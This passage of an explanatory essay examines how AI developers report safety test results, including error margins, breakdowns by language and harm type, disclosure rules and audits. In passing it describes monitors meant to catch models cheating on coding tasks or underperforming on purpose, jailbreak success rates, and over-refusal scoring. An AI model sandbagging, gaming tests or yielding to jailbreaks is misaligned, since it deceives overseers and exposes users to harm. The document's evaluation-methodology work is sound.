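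OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and Wilson intervals for some tests of whether a monitor can catch a model underperforming on purpose. It gives neither intervals nor counts for its table of bad outcomes in office software, where many differences are less than one percentage point.

OpenAI also has a minimum size for some of its monitoring results. It treats a result as unreliable if the monitor had fewer than three cases of the target behavior to detect, such as cheating on a coding task. It then either withholds the result or, in one set of charts, marks it with a hollow symbol. Three is a very low bar, since a monitor that catches three cases out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%. OpenAI's staff also read the cases when one of two models seemed easier to monitor on a test about asking for permission, and found that the gap came mostly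 from two misses by a confused monitor.

Neither Google DeepMind's May card for Gemini 3.5 Flash nor its September card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives margins of error for the automated safety results. The newer card labels its safety rows "Lower is better", so the direction of each change is clear. Multilingual safety got worse by 5.4 points, which the company calls a slight regression. Suppose violations rose from 10% to 15.4%. With 100 prompts per model, the margin on that change would be about ±9 points, and the rise could be noise. With 1,000, it would be about ±3, and the model would almost certainly be worse in languages other than English. Google DeepMind writes that it expects variation in these results, so it presumably has some idea of how much. Publishing that figure would let readers judge whether the rise could be noise.

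### Why a noisy breakdown is still useful

An average failure rate can be precise about the whole mix of prompts without showing how much evidence there is for any one part. From a row that reads "Hindi, weapons: 0 failures in 5, true rate up to 45%", a customer in Delhi can see that the developer has barely tested this use. A developer could argue that 112 noisy rates like this are worse than one reliable average, because readers will seize on the worst cell and ignore its interval. Some surely will, but if the developer publishes only the average, with its margin of less than a point, the customer can't see that only five prompts tested this use.

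Herlihy and colleagues had wide intervals and found no detectable difference between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients who needed care. They concluded that their samples were too small to show whether a difference existed, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

Small cells can also be informative when the differences are large. In the invented example, 20 failures in 50 adversarial Hindi prompts give a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54% for the failure rate. The range is wide, but all of it is far above the 1% failure rate for plain English prompts.

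Noise is also a weaker excuse for some developers than for others. Anthropic's margin for Claude Mythos 5 on the main harmful-request test, ±0.20 points, fits about 27,000 responses. With that many, split evenly, and a failure rate of 5%, the margins would be:

| Breakdown | Number of rates | Responses per rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27,000 | ±0.3 points |
| By language | 7 | 3,860 | ±0.7 points |
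| By policy area | 16 | 1,690 | ±1.0 points |
| By both | 112 | 241 | ±2.8 points |

The margins would be wider if many of the responses came from the same prompts. Even with margins twice as wide, a table by language would easily show a language in which the model failed 19% of the time, and a table by policy area would show a 13-point drop on illegal substances.

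## Whether the detail should be published, and what rules require

Anthropic seems to have enough data to report reliable results by language or policy area, so small samples can't fully explain why its recent cards give only the average. A developer may have other reasons, some of them good, to keep a breakdown private.

### The case for publication

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made an early case for publishing the detail in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023). They complained that researchers mostly reported averages and rarely released the result for each test item, so nobody else could break the averages down either. Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break results down by any task feature likely to affect performance, explain how they averaged, label each test item with its features, and publish every individual result.

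The argument for publishing safety results by condition has four premises: failure rates differ between conditions, readers care about some conditions more than others, they can't work out the separate rates from the average, and they would do something useful with those rates if they had them.

There is plenty of evidence that failure rates differ. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The best model scored 86.2% overall and the worst 52.4%. The gap between the two subjects was about twice the gap between the best and worst models, so the subject of a request could matter more than the choice of model.

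Compliance rates also vary from one request to the next. In early December 2026 Arena, a company known for ranking models by users' votes, released a test of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test gave every model the same 735 harmful requests, taken from real conversations, five times each. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, puts the average compliance rate at about 15%, with 18.9% for scams and 11.6% for cyberattacks. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. It complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests and refused the rest all five times. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of them.

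When the rates hardly differ, as with Claude Opus 4.6's results by language, a developer can write one sentence instead of a table. Saying that no language's rate was above 1% tells readers most of what they need.

An average also applies only to readers whose mix of prompts matches the test's. In the invented example with English and Hindi prompts, the overall failure rate was 3.9%. Suppose one company serves only English speakers, and 1% of their harmful requests include a jailbreak. It should expect a failure rate of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 6%, or about 1.1%. Another company serves only Hindi speakers, and 10% of their harmful requests include a jailbreak. Its rate would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40%, or 7.6%. The companies can calculate these figures from the four separate rates but not from the average. An attacker who can choose any condition would use Hindi prompts with a jailbreak, where the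 failure rate is 40%.

Readers have few other ways to get the separate rates. An average at best puts limits on them, because many different sets of rates can produce the same average. Outsiders can run their own tests, but Burnell and colleagues point out that this gets more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow. Outsiders also usually can't test a commercial model with its safeguards off, as its developer can. And they rarely have a second set of results to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported any results.

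The weakest premise is probably that readers would act on the figures, though some have. The companies in Buolamwini and Gebru's study worked on the gaps after the results came out. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt because of Fable 5.1's poor results in conversations about self-harm. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew this would have good reason to keep its radiologists.

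Cisco suggests specific rules for businesses. It wants attack success rates for every new model, broken down by family of attack. A business would hold back a release that got worse on the three most effective attack procedures, and would have a person review any model with a gap of more than 15 percentage points between testing regimes. These are proposals from a company that sells security products, and they don't show how many buyers would read the success rates.

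A breakdown can also lead readers to act too quickly. In Arena's test, models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for models that began with a written reply. The written reply may be a sign of the refusal and not its cause, since a model that is already going to refuse will naturally start with text. A company could make its agent write something before it uses any tools, and that might help, but these figures don't show that it would.

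### Help for attackers

The most serious objection to publishing the detail is that it shows attackers where a model is weak. If a card showed that a model refused requests about biological weapons reliably in English but much less reliably in one other language, an attacker would know which language to try.

Publishing the detail would save an attacker very little for most results. Someone can try seven languages in a few minutes, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the price of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58. An attacker who knows the failure rate still has to write a prompt that works. The customers who would have to defend against the attack have less time and less reason to look for it than the attacker does.

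The objection is stronger for the few cells where one success could be catastrophic. An unskilled attacker might give up before finding the right combination of language and technique, and a published table could show it to them before they do. A developer could reasonably withhold the language breakdown for biological weapons, but the objection is a weak reason to withhold it for fraud or eating disorders.

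Developers can also show more to some readers than to others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Under this standard, a developer may leave a sensitive detail out of its public report if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The report must then include a statement from that party about what it saw. Anthropic used a simpler form of this compromise when it published its August 2026 risk report with redactions.

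Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes matching scrutiny to the danger. Companies would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that governments' expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for such models. If so, officials could make better use of a detailed table on biological weapons than the public could.

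When only a few people see the table, everyone else has to trust them. A government institute can confirm that testers worked hard and that a weakness is minor, but customers still can't apply the hidden rates to their own mix of requests. Publishing late is sometimes better than not publishing at all. A developer could fix the weakness, check the fix, and put both the old and new rates in its next card, as software companies often describe a security flaw once they have released a patch.

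### Training to the table

A developer that knows which categories will appear in a public table has a reason to work on those and neglect the others. This is partly the purpose of a table, since a row for Hindi may lead a company to make its model safer in Hindi. But the model may learn only to handle the test prompts and stay just as unsafe on similar requests.

Gray Swan publishes results for each model and hazard but keeps its test items private, so that they stay out of training data. Developers can do the same with their own tests. They can also keep some attackers out of training, as OpenAI does. Reporting only an average does little to prevent a developer from training on the test, because the developer can train on the prompts behind an average just as easily.

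A developer might also publish only the categories that make it look good. Anthropic published an overall rate for Fable 5.1, and without it readers could not have told that the model did worse on the policy areas that had no tables of their own. This is a good reason to include an overall rate even in a card with a detailed breakdown.

Researchers in other sciences usually address this problem by choosing the categories before they see the results. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends thinking about what to report before a study begins, since researchers who choose afterwards may select only the positive findings. Burnell and colleagues give similar advice for breakdowns. Outside testers can take the choice away from developers by running the same tests on every model. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) did this for 24 models, using five benchmarks that cover six kinds of risk,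 including fraud, harassment and sexual content.

A company that publishes a bad result will also get bad press that a rival avoids by publishing only an average. Burnell and colleagues report that many researchers avoid releasing individual results because they fear someone will find flaws in their systems. Companies presumably fear this more, since they have more money at stake. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of publishing first.

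### One number for buyers

Few people who choose a model for their company will read a 200-page system card. Most want to know which of several models is safest. Cards are a poor guide to this because each developer uses its own tests.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a single safety score for each of dozens of models, which is probably the strongest case for a summary. The company, which tests AI models independently, launched its Safety Index on December 1. The index combines versions of four public tests with a fifth that the company wrote, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

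The index is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. Refusing harmful requests carries more weight, but over-refusal also lowers the score.

Artificial Analysis also limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This makes the score easier to defend, because it avoids disputes that averaging people's views can't settle, such as whether a political joke is harmful.

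Still, the weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 99%. In a weighted average with 70% of the weight on refusals, A scores 90.5 and B scores 89.2. With equal weights, A scores 87.5 and B scores 92. A leads only when refusals have more than about 66% of the weight. A bank that runs an internal assistant and a company that runs a public chatbot could reasonably prefer different models, and neither can choose well from the combined score. *Rigor in AI* gives a related example from recommender systems, where averaging by rating, by user or by item can lead to contradictory conclusions about which system is best.

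Test conditions also affect the score. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers. It does this to simulate a motivated attacker, who could download an open model and leave the filters off. This is sensible for measuring misuse, but the score overstates the risk for a company that plans to run an open model behind good filters of its own.

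Artificial Analysis charts refusal rates separately from the combined index, and its launch article has sections on adversarial techniques and on how models refused. The five evaluations also break down the score to some extent, since AA-Safety-Adversarial covers only attacks. However, the risk categories are divided by kind of harm rather than by language, so the index is little help to a buyer who wants to know how a model performs in Hindi.

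This objection is a good argument for putting a summary on the first page, but not for leaving out the rest. Burnell and colleagues accept that averages are useful for quick comparisons and ask for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" them. They also accept that labeling test items takes work and that detailed results need more space, and suggest putting long tables online. A developer worried about length could print the average, name the worst condition with its rate, and link to a file with everything else. A buyer in a hurry would then have only one extra number to read. Small samples are a problem for such a file, but printing the intervals and the number of prompts mostly addresses it.

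### Europe's code and California's law

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The European Commission (2025) released the chapter that July, and it applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties. A developer can therefore decline to sign and comply another way.

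The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the extra documentation for the riskiest models to the safety chapter, so the transparency chapter isn't the place to look for safety results.

Developers who sign the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. The report must include all test results relevant to systemic risks, explain how the testers ran and scored each test, and compare scores across model versions and test settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would let officials check whether the prompts fit their label.

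The comparison across settings is a kind of breakdown, but the Code doesn't list which settings a developer has to compare. A company could report results for two levels of reasoning effort, pool the results for all languages, and plausibly claim to have complied.

The rules on elicitation are stricter. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The methods must match both what likely attackers could do and how people will use the model. Signatories must then describe their methods in the report to the AI Office.

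The Code requires considerable detail for regulators, but signatories have to publish only a summarized version of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, which requires transparency reports, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to break the results down or describe how they elicited the model's capabilities.

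SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most results in a system card, including those on self-harm, bias and eating disorders, fall outside this definition. The transparency report must list the languages a model supports, but the developer doesn't have to say how safely the model behaves in any of them.

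The report is public, but companies may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then at least tell that something is missing, which they can't do when a card omits a table of results by language.

### Three proposed standards

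STREAM is more specific about test conditions than either set of rules. Most of its 28 criteria set a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere.

Three of the criteria matter most for breakdowns:

- The report must name the versions of the model that the developer tested and the safeguards that were active.
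- It must list the elicitation methods, including prompts, tools and scaffolds. Full credit requires much more detail, such as time limits and how the testers designed their prompts.
- It must give results under major changes to the test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that nobody ran such tests.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a table of scores for an invented model. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% if it also has more time and the testers keep the best of five answers. The table would show readers that the standard score badly understates what a determined user could get.

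STREAM doesn't require results by language or by topic within biology. A developer can get full credit without running alternative tests if it explains why. Mitchell and colleagues similarly asked developers to account for relevant factors they had not tested. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, and that a report on a badly flawed test could meet the standard.

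*Evaluation Cards* takes a different approach. Reuel and colleagues argue that developers have rarely adopted documentation forms that they have to fill in by hand, so their system collects existing results automatically and displays them on a public site. It files each score under a hierarchy with five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. An average over seven languages would be a result for a whole benchmark, while the result for Hindi would be a split. The site can show the Hindi result only if somebody has published it, and no field is compulsory. It does flag missing test settings, and it has separate views for researchers and for policy readers, which partly answers the complaint that detailed cards are too long. (*EvalCards* (2025) is a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name.)

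Gringras proposes a Scaffold Safety Scorecard as a standard part of model cards. It would mainly be a table of safety rates for each combination of benchmark and deployment configuration, so it would require a breakdown of the results. It would also include the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine that here means the average number of questions per extra failure caused by a configuration. If a scaffold lowers the safety rate by d, the number is 1/d. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the overall rate by 7.3 points, or one extra failure in about 14 questions. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, the drop was 37.8 points, or one extra failure in fewer than three questions.

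Each scorecard would also carry a stamp showing whether the testers registered their plans in advance, whether the assessors were blinded, and how well the results agreed when cross-checked. Anthropic's separate rates for the API and claude.ai are a small step in this direction, but they compare only two of its own configurations.

| | Status | Results by condition | Elicitation details | What the public sees |
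|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Across model versions and test settings, with no fixed list | Required | A summary, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Not required | Not required | A summary, with redactions |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Under changed test conditions, or a statement that there were no such tests | Required | The full report, except sensitive details |
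| Evaluation Cards | Voluntary | Shown if someone has published them | Flagged if missing | Everything the site has collected |
| Scaffold Safety Scorecard | Proposal | For each benchmark and deployment configuration | Not its main subject | The whole table, in the model card |

Under any of these, a developer could still publish one rate for all the languages it tested.

### What outside reviews have found

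In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. All three predate STREAM, so the results show ordinary practice at the time, not a failure to follow the standard.

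Eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met at all. The unmet criteria included full details of elicitation and an example question from the test. Individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined totals. The best-documented test in the Gemini report fully or partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude Opus 4 report and 11 of 20 for the best in the o3 report.

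In one of their examples, a single test condition hid a difference between two models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice, and both models scored 59%. A reader would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology lab problems. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to find every correct choice. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format could probably no longer distinguish the two models.

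Reed and colleagues also found that the Gemini report left out a useful comparison with human experts. It compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When they added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

The audit behind *Evaluation Cards* covers far more results but makes simpler checks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same result, outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a difference comes from the test conditions or from a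 mistake.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Two of its six domains are closest to the subject of disclosure:

| | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
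| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

The index praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI for the breadth of its testing. It finds "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on AI research ability. The grades are based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they don't reflect the cards for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

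A B+ for information sharing doesn't mean that a company publishes detailed tables of test results. The ten indicators in that domain include whether a company publishes its system prompts, signed certain voluntary commitments, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore raise its grade without releasing any new test results. The risk assessment domain has an indicator for elicitation, but none of the 37 indicators specifically covers whether a company reports results by language, group or type of attack.

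The grades are also averages. Seven experts each graded the companies using weights they chose themselves, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C+ could mean that all seven roughly agreed, or that some thought the company was doing well and others thought it was failing.
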